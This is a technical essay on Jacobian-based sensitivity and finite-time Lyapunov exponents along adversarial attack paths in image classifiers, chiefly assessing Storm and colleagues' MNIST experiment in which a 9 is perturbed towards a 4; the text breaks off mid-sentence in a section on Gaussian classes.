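# Local sensitivity along adversarial perturbation paths in classifiers, and what it shows about unseen inputs

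## Classifiers, local sensitivity and gradient-based perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a scanned digit, to one class from a fixed list. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary images, but anyone who can compute a network's gradients can usually find a small change to the pixels that changes the predicted class, even though a person would call the image unchanged. The change to the pixels is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

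A classifier's local sensitivity is how strongly its output responds to a tiny change in the input, and it can be measured at each point on the path from a clean image to an adversarial one. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) did this for a network trained on handwritten digits. They moved an image of a 9 towards the class 4 and found that the sensitivity was low at first, rose as the image approached the point where the classification changes, and eventually fell again. They inferred that a pattern they had measured on the training images also holds for nearby images that the network had not been trained on. Assessing that inference requires a few definitions and one identity from calculus.

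### From an input to a label

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so an input $x$ is a list of 784 numbers. From these the network computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, with $K = 10$ for digits. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

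People commonly read these numbers as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the largest logit always gives the same label.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, locate it with a single number, the logit of the true class $y$ minus the largest other logit:

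$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

This logit margin is positive where the classifier is right, negative where it is wrong, and zero on the boundary.

In logit space, the boundary between two classes is the plane where their logits are equal, but in input space, where the coordinates are pixels, it can have almost any shape. Training pushes the logits apart, but Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* that a large margin between logits does not imply a large margin in input space. An image with a logit margin of 10 can still be very close to the boundary if the logits change steeply enough around it.

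### The Jacobian and its size

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is $\partial z_k / \partial x_i$, so for digits it has 10 rows and 784 columns. It gives the first-order response to a small change $\delta$:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the whole list of logits. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) spells out the condition: for sufficiently small $\delta$ the higher-order terms are negligible, and the Jacobian alone governs how stable the prediction is. Adversarial perturbations are small to the eye. Whether they are small in this sense is another matter.

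By the chain rule, a network's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so amplification compounds with depth. Storm and colleagues therefore use the maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), which is the logarithm of the Jacobian's largest singular value, divided by the number of layers.

The Jacobian $J$ maps the sphere of all length-one changes $\delta$ around $x$ to an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's longest half-axis has length $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value of $J$, also called the spectral norm. The input direction that $J$ maps onto this axis is the stretching direction. To compute both, one finds the largest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$, which is $\sigma_1^2$, and its eigenvector, which is the stretching direction.

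The Frobenius norm is a different measure of size, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k,i} J_{ki}^2} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}$$

For a Jacobian with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the spectral norm $\sigma_1$ is 3 and the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. The gap can be much larger. Sokolić and colleagues compare matrices with $M$ rows of length one. The Frobenius norm of these matrices is always $\sqrt{M}$, but the spectral norm is $\sqrt{M}$ when the rows all point the same way and only 1 when they are at right angles to one another. The spectral norm measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, while the Frobenius norm combines all directions. A paper that reports "the Jacobian norm" could mean either.

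Measured sensitivity depends as much on the layer at which the Jacobian is taken as on the norm. Taking the Jacobian after the softmax multiplies it by a factor that shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches one. The Jacobian for a confidently classified image can therefore be large at the logits and close to zero at the probabilities.

Moving an input in most directions barely changes a classifier's output. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports singular values for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 numbers per image. At the layer just before the logits, typically only 10 to 15 singular values are clearly different from zero. This is partly because a matrix with $m$ rows cannot have more than $m$ non-zero singular values, but it still fits the observation that random noise rarely changes a label. Yu and colleagues plotted the logit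 margin around test images and found that the boundary was far away along random directions but very close along the directions that attacks use, in some cases within one grey level out of 255.

There is a catch in using the stretching direction to reason about labels. It is the direction in which the output as a whole changes most, and if all ten logits rise together the output changes a great deal while the label stays put. For the label only the difference between two logits counts. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, accordingly estimate the distance from $x$ to the boundary between its class $a$ and another class $b$ as

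$$d \approx \frac{|z_a(x) - z_b(x)|}{\|\nabla z_a(x) - \nabla z_b(x)\|_2}$$

which is the gap divided by the rate at which it can close. The estimate treats that rate as constant all the way to the boundary.

### One step, and many steps

The simplest gradient-based attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

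$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\big)$$

Here $\ell(x, y)$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, usually $-\log p_y$. The attacker runs the network once and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each component and shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

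For a linear model, discarding the gradient's magnitudes and keeping only its signs does not weaken the perturbation. Suppose the score is $w \cdot x$ and no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The score changes most when each pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the change equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the score moves by 3.92, although each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average.

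For logistic regression, which passes one linear score through a sigmoid, the method therefore finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on attacked ones, at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For a deep network, the gradient at $x$ describes only the immediate surroundings, so a single large step may fail, but it often works. At the same $\varepsilon$, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed for speed and not to find the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still gives the same formula.

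Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones, and also gave a version that steers towards a chosen class $t$:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x_n - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x_n, t)\big) \Big\}$$

At each step the attacker computes the loss as though $t$ were the correct answer. The minus sign moves the image in the direction that lowers this loss, which raises the probability of $t$. Every pixel changes by the step size $\alpha$. Clipping then brings any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the legal range, back within those limits. The next step recomputes the gradient at the new point. The untargeted version uses the true label and a plus sign.

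Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because on ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, an untargeted attack tends to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed with another. They set $\alpha$ to one grey level and used a rule of thumb to choose enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the allowed box. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the one-step attack halved the accuracy even at the smallest $\varepsilon$, then lowered it little further until $\varepsilon$ reached 32 grey levels. The iterative targeted attack made the network misclassify most images at fairly small $\varepsilon$. Neither method guarantees that the label will change.

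In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated the iterated attack as projected gradient descent, a general method for finding the highest loss within an allowed region. They restarted the attack from many random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the endpoints were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the region. One image therefore has many adversarial paths, and a sensitivity profile describes only one of them.

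A two-class classifier needs only one logit, because only the difference between the two scores matters. In a two-dimensional example, the logit is $z = 2x_1$ and the probability of the first class is the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The input $(1.5, 0)$ has logit 3 and is 1.5 away from the boundary, which is the line $x_1 = 0$. An attack towards the other class with $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers $x_1$ by 0.5 per step and doesn't change $x_2$, because the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero.

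| Steps taken | Input | Logit | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1.0, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

The third step lands on the boundary, and a fourth would cross it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, clipping would hold $x_1$ at 0.5 and the attack would fail. The first-order estimate of the distance, $3/2$, is exact here because the logit has the same slope everywhere. An input can therefore cross a decision boundary without any increase in the logit's sensitivity.

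### From local slopes to the change along a path

In a deep network the slope varies from point to point, and the first-order estimate can be badly off. An exact relation replaces it. Let $x'$ be the end of the perturbation and follow the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, writing $\phi(s) = f(x + s(x' - x))$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. The chain rule gives the rate of change along the line:

$$\phi'(s) = J\big(x + s(x' - x)\big)\,(x' - x)$$

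Integrating from 0 to 1, and using the fact that the integral of a derivative is the total change, yields

$$f(x') - f(x) = \left( \int_0^1 J\big(x + s(x' - x)\big)\, ds \right) (x' - x)$$

Sokolić and colleagues prove this identity as a theorem and call the matrix in the large brackets the "average Jacobian". The identity holds for displacements of any length along a straight line. The iterates of an attack may zigzag, in which case one can apply the identity to each segment and add the results.

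The same reasoning applies to the logit margin. The drop in the margin divided by the distance travelled equals the average slope along the line. Suppose an image has a margin of 3, and the margin initially falls by 1 per unit of distance along the attack's line. At that rate, the boundary would be 3 units away. If the attack reaches it after 1.5 units, the average slope was 2. A slope that starts at 1 and averages 2 must exceed 2 somewhere, so sensitivity rose along the line, regardless of the network's architecture.

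The identity does not determine where along the path the slope rises. The slope could climb steadily from 1 to 3, peaking at the boundary. It could also be 4 for a half-unit stretch in the middle and 1 everywhere else, including at the boundary. Both profiles reduce a margin of 3 to zero over 1.5 units. Showing that the slope peaks at the boundary and falls beyond it therefore requires measurement.

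The slope along a line is also only a lower bound on the gradient's norm. At the start, the margin might fall far more steeply in a direction the attack did not take, in which case the gradient's norm need not have risen. This is a real possibility for sign-based attacks, which do not move along the gradient. The margin's gradient is the difference between two rows of the logits' Jacobian, so its norm is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ is the Jacobian's largest singular value. An average slope of 2 therefore guarantees that $\sigma_1$ is at least $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, somewhere on the line.

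Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the logits for a network trained on MNIST without any defence. The norm averaged 0.14 at the original images and 0.1877, about a third higher, at images perturbed by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. This rough comparison covers only the two ends of the paths, not the points between them.

The identity can also guarantee that the label stays the same near a correctly classified image. If the largest singular value at the logits never exceeds $S$ within some ball around the image, then no input inside that ball and closer to the image than $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,S)$ can have a different label. Sokolić and colleagues build their bounds on this kind of reasoning. The limit $S$ has to hold everywhere in the ball, but measurements along an adversarial path cover only one line through a space of 784 dimensions.

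### Fresh draws, perturbed copies and far-away points

Unseen inputs can be of very different kinds. One kind is a fresh draw, a new example from the same source as the training data, such as one of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. The central quantity in statistical learning theory is the generalisation error, the difference between the average error on the training set and the expected error on fresh draws. Sokolić and colleagues bound this error in terms of the distance $\gamma$ from the training images to the decision boundary. The main term of their bound falls as the inverse square root of the number of training examples and scales as $\gamma^{-k/2}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on which the inputs are assumed to lie.

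So a local fact about training images carries over to fresh draws, given enough examples. However, with $k = 10$, halving the distance to the boundary multiplies the bound's main term by 32. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) adds empirical support. It finds that the norm of the Jacobian can predict generalisation, and that this norm varies drastically with the distance from the training data manifold.

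A slightly perturbed training image differs from a fresh draw because it is not chosen at random. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the data source supplies an image and an adversary then picks the worst change from an allowed set. Accuracy on fresh draws therefore does not determine accuracy on perturbed images. Yu and colleagues compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, both about 90% accurate on clean images. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.0% for the normally trained network and 44.71% for the one that had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs).

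*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but that others exist on it, and that robustness to those on the manifold is clearly related to generalisation. A perturbed copy that remains a plausible digit has much in common with a new sample from the data distribution, though standard attacks do not usually produce such copies.

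Far from all data, a network's behaviour may have little to do with what it learned. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, b)$ for an incoming signal $b$, almost always give confident predictions there. The reason follows from a lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). As an input is scaled up, the ReLU network eventually acts as a single affine function, which multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. The Jacobian of the logits then stops changing, the gap between the top two logits typically grows in proportion to the distance, and the largest probability tends to one. The sensitivity of the probabilities therefore falls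 towards zero even though the inputs are meaningless, so low sensitivity there does not show that a prediction is trustworthy.

Good behaviour on familiar data also does not determine how a network behaves far from that data. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, examined how a network's initial weights affect the trained result. They found many changes to the initial weights that barely affect the trained network's outputs on familiar data but alter its outputs far from that data.

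Storm and colleagues draw an inference about perturbed copies, and their direct evidence for it comes from copies along a path that an attack selected. This leaves open which facts measurable at the training data still hold for fresh draws, perturbed copies and far-away points, and the answer is separate for each.

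## The path from a handwritten 9 to a 4

The experiment with the 9 and the 4 appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in February 2024, in a short article mostly about how a trained network uses its layers to separate classes. Storm and colleagues studied this with a tool borrowed from the study of chaos. Near the end of the article, they use the adversarial path to check whether the pattern they found also holds away from the training images.

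### Layers as time steps

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that carries the state forward in time. A feed-forward network fits this description if one counts layers instead of seconds. The state after layer $\ell$ is the list $x^{(\ell)}$ of that layer's neuron outputs, and the rule is

$$x^{(\ell)} = g\big(W^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell-1)} - \theta^{(\ell)}\big)$$

with a weight matrix $W^{(\ell)}$, a list of thresholds $\theta^{(\ell)}$ and an activation function $g$ that acts on each entry separately. Storm and colleagues used $g = \tanh$, an S-shaped curve that rises from $-1$ to $1$ and is steepest at zero.

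In a chaotic system, two states that start almost together drift apart exponentially, roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, and the rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Strictly speaking, $\lambda$ is a limit for infinite time. A network stops after $L$ hidden layers, so the article uses the finite-time version, the FTLE:

$$\lambda_1^{(L)}(x) = \frac{1}{L} \log \sigma_1\big(J_L(x)\big), \qquad J_L = D^{(L)} W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}$$

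Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, the logarithm is natural, and the diagonal matrix $D^{(\ell)}$ holds the slopes of $\tanh$ at the neurons of layer $\ell$.

Dividing by $L$ makes the exponent a rate per layer, which hides the size of the total effect. In an invented example with 16 layers, an exponent of 0.1 means that the network stretches a tiny change by a factor of $e^{1.6}$, about 5, while an exponent of $-0.1$ means that it shrinks the change to about 0.2 of its size. Two exponents that look close together on a colour scale can therefore represent a 25-fold difference in sensitivity.

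The weights are the same for every input, so the exponent varies only through the slopes in $D^{(\ell)}$. The slope of $\tanh$ is 1 at zero but 0.07 at 2, so the network is sensitive at inputs that leave many neurons in the steep middle of the curve and insensitive at inputs that saturate them.

The article acknowledges that the analogy with chaos is imperfect because the rule changes from layer to layer, the number of neurons may change too, and training selects the weights. Training matters most here because, if the weights were random, the exponent would approach the same value for every input as the network got deeper, according to a theorem on products of random matrices. Lasting differences between inputs in a deep network therefore come from training.

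The Jacobian stops at the last hidden layer, before the softmax. In the linear example with the logit $z = 2x_1$, the logit's slope is 2 everywhere, but the slope of the probability rises from 0.09 at the starting point to 0.5 on the boundary because the sigmoid is steepest there. A rise and fall in the slope of the probabilities would therefore be unsurprising for almost any classifier, but the same pattern in the exponent at the last hidden layer needs another explanation, because that exponent does not include the softmax.

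### A ridge around a circle

The article begins with a problem in which each input is a point in the plane and the two classes lie inside and outside a circle. Storm and colleagues generated 40,000 points, trained fully connected networks of various widths and depths on 90% of them, and kept the rest for testing. Each network had a single output, with a target of $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and was trained to minimise the squared error. All the networks classified at least 98% of the points correctly.

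After training the networks, they computed the exponent across the plane. In narrow, deep networks, the large positive values formed a ridge along the circular decision boundary, with low values on both sides. The article describes the two sides as basins of attraction, with the layers pulling points on the same side together and pushing points on opposite sides apart.

A toy network with one neuron per layer, each computing $\tanh(1.5\,x)$, shows how this can happen. An input of exactly 0 stays at 0 through every layer, while positive inputs move towards 0.86 and negative inputs move towards $-0.86$. If the sign of the final value determines the class, the decision boundary is at 0.

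| Start | Value after 8 layers | Stretch after 4 layers | Stretch after 8 layers | FTLE over 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 25.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 3.4 | 0.7 | −0.04 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | −0.93 |

At 0, every layer multiplies a tiny change by 1.5. For a start at 0.1, the first few layers also enlarge the change, but the value then reaches the flat part of the curve, where each further layer shrinks the change. After four layers, the stretch at 0.1 is two thirds of the stretch at 0, but after eight it is about a thirty-sixth. The extra layers therefore make the ridge both higher and narrower.

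Depth had a similar effect in the trained networks, where the contrast between ridge and background grew with the number of layers. The stretching directions also became perpendicular to the ridge, so a small step across the boundary changed the last hidden layer a great deal, while a small step along it had almost no effect. Storm and colleagues also report in their June 2023 preprint that the second singular value was below 1 and fell exponentially with depth, so deep networks stretched only one direction in the plane, the one pointing across the boundary. Fluid physicists look for ridges of this kind, called Lagrangian coherent structures, to find the lines that separate regions of a flow.

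Unlike in the toy network, the ridge does not keep growing with depth. A trained network needs an output difference of order one between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary, and fitting them requires no further stretching. If such neighbours are typically 0.01 apart, a total stretch of about 100 is enough, whether the network has 8 layers or 16. The preprint mentions, without showing the data, that denser training points gave a higher ridge, as this explanation predicts.

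### Where the ridges vanish

Width works against the ridges. As Storm and colleagues added neurons per layer, the contrast faded until the exponent was nearly the same across the whole plane, although the networks still classified well. To find out where this happens, they averaged the exponent on the boundary and at the centre of the plane, for networks that they had trained for 200 epochs to at least 99% accuracy. On the boundary, $L$ times the exponent settled at a constant $C_d$ that did not depend on the width $N$. At the centre it followed

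$$L\,\lambda_{\text{centre}} \approx -C_c L + \log N$$

for sufficiently deep networks. The centre therefore becomes less sensitive with depth and more sensitive with width. The ridge is gone when the centre has caught up with the boundary, and setting the two expressions equal gives the critical width:

$$N_c \sim \exp(C_d + C_c L)$$

With the invented constants $C_d = 2$ and $C_c = 0.3$, the critical width $N_c$ is about 80 neurons per layer for 8 layers and about 900 for 16. Under the same formulas, the stretch on the ridge is $N_c/N$ times the stretch at the centre. A network with 16 layers of 20 neurons would then be about 45 times as sensitive on the boundary as at the centre, and one with 16 layers of 450 neurons only twice as sensitive. According to the article, the precise form of the law may depend on the details of training, but the critical width depends very strongly on depth.

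Storm and colleagues suggest that a network can tell the classes apart without a ridge because a wide layer scatters the inputs across so many dimensions that a plane can separate the classes, even if the scattering is random. To test this, they froze the hidden weights at random values in a network with two hidden layers and trained only the output weights. The classification error fell as they increased the width, though a fully trained network still did better. The doctoral thesis *Understanding machine learning through dynamical-systems methods* later describes the same two regimes, one in which networks align their sensitivity with the decision boundaries and one in which the embeddings appear random.

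After training, the distribution of exponents no longer depended on the variance of the initial weights, provided that the initial exponents were not too large. In narrow networks, the distribution was centred on zero, with positive values on the ridges and negative values elsewhere. So the ridges depend on the network being narrow for its depth, but probably not on its particular initial weights.

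### From the plane to digits

For MNIST, Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each and a softmax output for the ten digits. It was 98.88% accurate. With about 22,000 weights and thresholds, the network is tiny by current standards.

A ridge in 784 dimensions can't be drawn, so the researchers computed the exponent for each image in the full input space and then plotted the images in two dimensions. To get the coordinates, they inserted a two-neuron layer just before the softmax and retrained only that layer and the output. The two numbers that arrive at these neurons are the image's coordinates.

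On this map the training images form ten clusters, one per digit. The exponents are very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and much larger and positive in the surrounding areas, which looks like the circle problem. However, the extra layer learned its coordinates by separating the ten digits, so it would tend to show ten clusters in any case, and two images that are close on the map can be far apart in pixel space. The colours are more informative than the layout because they come from the original network and the original inputs.

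The article therefore supports the picture with two correlations that do not depend on the map. One is that classification error was higher for test images with larger exponents. The 10,000 test images are fresh draws, so this is evidence about one kind of unseen input. But the network makes few mistakes, and if the 98.88% accuracy refers to the test set, the whole error curve is based on about 112 misclassified digits.

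The other correlation is with predictive uncertainty. Storm and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks with the same layout but different initial weights (ten of them, according to the preprint), averaged their softmax outputs and computed the entropy of the average:

$$H = -\sum_i \bar{p}_i \log \bar{p}_i$$

If all the networks classify an image as a 9 with probability 1, $H$ is 0. If half do so and the other half classify it as a 4 with probability 1, $H$ is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Images with large exponents tended to have high entropy, so the network tends to be most sensitive at images that are generally ambiguous for networks of this design.

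The article takes the two correlations as confirmation that the ridges mark the decision boundaries. The correlations make this plausible, since errors and disagreement are common near a boundary. But neither one measures distance to the boundary, and a network can also misclassify an image far from any boundary. The circle experiment is stronger evidence because both the boundary and the ridge are visible there.

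### The attack

The adversarial path starts at an image in the cluster of 9s, and the attack changes the pixels in small steps towards class 4. Storm and colleagues computed the exponent along the path and drew the path on the map as a coloured line. The exponent is small at first, increases as the path approaches the decision boundary, and eventually decreases.

They conclude from this that the correlation between large exponents and decision boundaries extends to "neighborhoods of the MNIST training set that contain patterns the network has not encountered". They also report that the stretching direction correlates with the direction of the attack, citing a supplementary figure.

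The inference is only that high sensitivity and a change of label occur together in the surroundings of the training images, as they do among the images themselves. Someone looking at the perturbed digit would presumably still call it a 9, so the network is wrong beyond the boundary. Its exponent is low there too, so a low exponent on the path does not indicate that the answer is right.

### How the path could have contradicted the inference

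The experiment was a real test of the claim because several profiles would have counted against it. The exponent could have stayed flat while the label changed, as the logit's slope does in the linear example. It could have peaked well before the boundary and been low again at the crossing, or risen at the boundary and stayed high throughout the region classified as 4. None of this happened on the path in the article. However, the three parts of the profile are not equally informative.

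The initial rise was close to inevitable, by the same averaging argument that applies to the logit margin. As an invented example, suppose the exponent at the clean 9 is $-0.1$, the whole perturbation has length 2, and the last hidden layer's activations have to move by 3 to get from a typical 9 to a typical 4. Along a straight line, the stretch must then average at least 1.5, so the exponent must reach about 0.025 somewhere. The same reasoning holds whenever an attack succeeds with a small perturbation from an insensitive starting point.

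The position of the peak and the fall beyond it are better evidence. They fit the idea that a perturbed 9 stays in the basin of the 9s until it reaches the ridge and then drops into the basin of the 4s, even though no training example lay on that route. The perturbed image could instead have ended in an intermediate state that no training image produces, with sensitivity still high. Saturation may account for part of the fall, since the outputs of $\tanh$ neurons cannot exceed 1 in magnitude and pushing them further in the same direction must eventually have less effect. The article shows the exponents only as colours and does not report how far the peak lies from the point where the label changes, which would be useful to know.

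The attack also follows the same gradients that the exponent measures. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \ell = J_L(x)^\top q$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden layer. Multiplying by $J_L^\top$ amplifies the part of $q$ that corresponds to the stretching direction by $\sigma_1$, and the remaining parts by the smaller singular values. If $\sigma_1 = 5$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.5$, and $q$ has equal components along these two and none elsewhere, the resulting gradient is within 6 degrees of the stretching direction. The match between the attack and the stretching direction is therefore largely what the algebra predicts when one singular value dominates. It would fail only if $q$ were nearly at right angles to the most amplified output direction, that is, if the network were stretching something that hardly matters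 for telling a 4 from a 9. The match does rule that out, which is a useful finding, but it is not a second, independent confirmation that the ridges extend to unseen inputs.

Following the gradient probably also affects which part of the boundary the path reaches. At each step the attack moves in a direction where the loss changes quickly, so it tends to cross the boundary where the network is steep. If the boundary also had gentler stretches, this kind of attack would seldom reach them. A search that uses only the predicted labels would be less prone to this bias.

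The article plots only one path. With 60,000 training images and nine wrong classes for each, there are 540,000 pairs of starting image and target class, and Mądry and colleagues showed with random restarts that even a single image has many adversarial paths. The digits 4 and 9 also look alike. A path between less similar digits, such as from a 0 to a 1, might have to pass through regions classified as other digits and cross several ridges. One path is enough to show that the pattern can occur away from the training images, but it is very weak evidence of how often it does.

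The circle problem cannot fill this gap. Its 36,000 training points are about as many as in a grid of 190 by 190, so nearly every stretch of the boundary has training points close by on both sides, and these force the network to change its output quickly in between. MNIST has more examples, but they lie in a far larger space. A grid with only two grey levels per pixel would have $2^{784}$ points, a number with 237 digits. Most of the boundary between the 9s and the 4s has no training image near it, so the argument that fixed the height of the ridge in the plane does not apply there. The network's behavior in those places depends on its architecture and on how training extends what it learned elsewhere.

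A path that crosses a boundary can show that the exponent is high where the label changes, but it cannot rule out high exponents elsewhere. Testing that would require searching the neighbourhoods of the training images for sensitive places and checking whether there is a boundary at each. A simple first comparison would be to move the same 9 by the same distance in random directions, where the exponent should stay low for as long as the label stays the same. The article reports no such comparison. With a network this small, it would also not be difficult to repeat the attack for a few thousand images and all target classes, recording the exponent at each crossing.

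### Wide networks and robustness

Storm and colleagues end the article by suggesting why wider networks resist adversarial attacks better, as Mądry and colleagues observed. They write that the disappearance of the ridges "may explain" this, arguing that a network is harder to attack the less it relies on ridges to represent the data. This is a conjecture, because the article measures the exponents of wide networks but reports no attacks on them.

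Their own measurements give some reason for doubt. In the circle problem, the ridge stayed the same height as the networks got wider, while the background rose to its level. The digit networks behaved similarly. As width increased, the mean exponent became positive and the spread between images shrank towards zero. A very wide network is thus uniformly sensitive, at a level that is not low. An attack on a narrow network first has to get the image out of an insensitive region, but in a wide network a small change to the clean image already has a large effect on the last hidden layer. Other things being equal, that should make the wide network easier to attack.

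The exponent doesn't account for the output weights, so a wide network with positive exponents might still be robust if its output weights make the logits insensitive to most of the movement in its last hidden layer. Checking this would require attacking networks of different widths and measuring the sensitivity of the logit margin along with the exponent. Methods that suppress the ridges during training come closer to testing the idea, because they change the ridges directly instead of through the width.

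### Larger networks

Storm and colleagues stated in the preprint that their method extends to other architectures, such as convolutional networks. The more careful published version says that similar conclusions hold for other architectures and for CIFAR-10, with figures in the supplement, but this statement is about the correlations with error and uncertainty and comes before the discussion of the adversarial path. The article's conclusions say only that the method "may extend" to residual networks and transformers, and leave the question for future work.

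As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the path experiment on a convolutional network or a transformer. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) still describes the link between ridges and boundaries as empirical, and proves for a simple model that a decision boundary need not lie on a ridge. The other relevant studies measure the exponent in larger networks, but not along an adversarial path.

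Liu, Akashi and colleagues cover the widest range of architectures in *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They first trained a five-layer network on a three-class problem in the plane and mapped its exponents. Positive values again appeared in regions closely tied to the decision, mostly in the first three layers, while the later layers contracted. They then computed exponents for ResNet50, a convolutional network with residual connections, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. These were positive overall and higher than in untrained networks. BERT-mini, a small text transformer with four encoder layers, also had positive exponents on film reviews.

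In the digit network, by contrast, the exponents at the centres of the digit clusters were close to zero or negative, so they had plenty of room to rise along the path. If ResNet50 already amplifies small changes to ordinary photographs, an attack could reach the boundary without passing through a region of unusual sensitivity, and the profile might be nearly flat. Or the exponents might start high and rise further. Liu and colleagues mapped exponents against class regions only for the two-dimensional problem, so their measurements are compatible with both possibilities.

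Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, used eight prompts to track the exponents of two small transformer language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, during training. Training made the individual layers much more expansive. In the smaller model, the mean exponent per layer, after subtracting the general growth of the signal, rose from 0.75 to 2.32. The exponent of the whole stack of layers rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1, because the direction that one layer stretches most was increasingly different from the one that the next layer stretches. The ratio Farid uses to measure this equals 1 when every layer passes its most stretched direction on to the next. It fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

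The sharp ridges in the narrow $\tanh$ networks depend on stretching that accumulates over many layers, and the transformers appear to lose much of that stretching along the way. It is hard to tell from these data whether enough remains to form a ridge, because Farid examined next-token prediction on a handful of prompts, with no class boundary to compare the exponents with.

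## Gaussian classes, where the sensitivity profile can be calculated

Nobody knows the ideal classifier of handwritten digits, so it is hard to tell whether the exponent had to rise and fall on the way from the 9 to the 4. With artificial data, we can choose the distribution of each class, derive the best possible classifier exactly and differentiate it. Panahi and colleagues do this for Gaussian classes, whose inputs scatter around a centre in a bell shape. They ask when a sensitivity ridge identifies a decision boundary, and get different answers for the probabilities, the logits and the last hidden layer.

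They write $\Lambda$ for the Jacobian's largest singular value. The FTLE peaks in the same places as $\Lambda$, so it is enough to look at $\Lambda$. (One line of definitions in the paper takes the logarithm twice. This is a misprint, and the theorems don't depend on it.)

### Two classes with equal spread

Suppose two classes are equally common, with centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The density of each class at $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\|x-\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

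$$\frac{\|x-\mu_0\|^2 - \|x-\mu_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the signed distance from the plane halfway between the centres, positive on the side of class 1. The $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel because the spreads are equal, which leaves a linear function. The true probability of class 1 at $x$ is therefore a sigmoid, $\eta = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$.

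With enough data, a network learns this function, provided that it can represent it and that training finds the lowest loss. Take the squared error between a prediction $p$ and a label of 0 or 1. Averaged over the labels that occur at $x$, the error is

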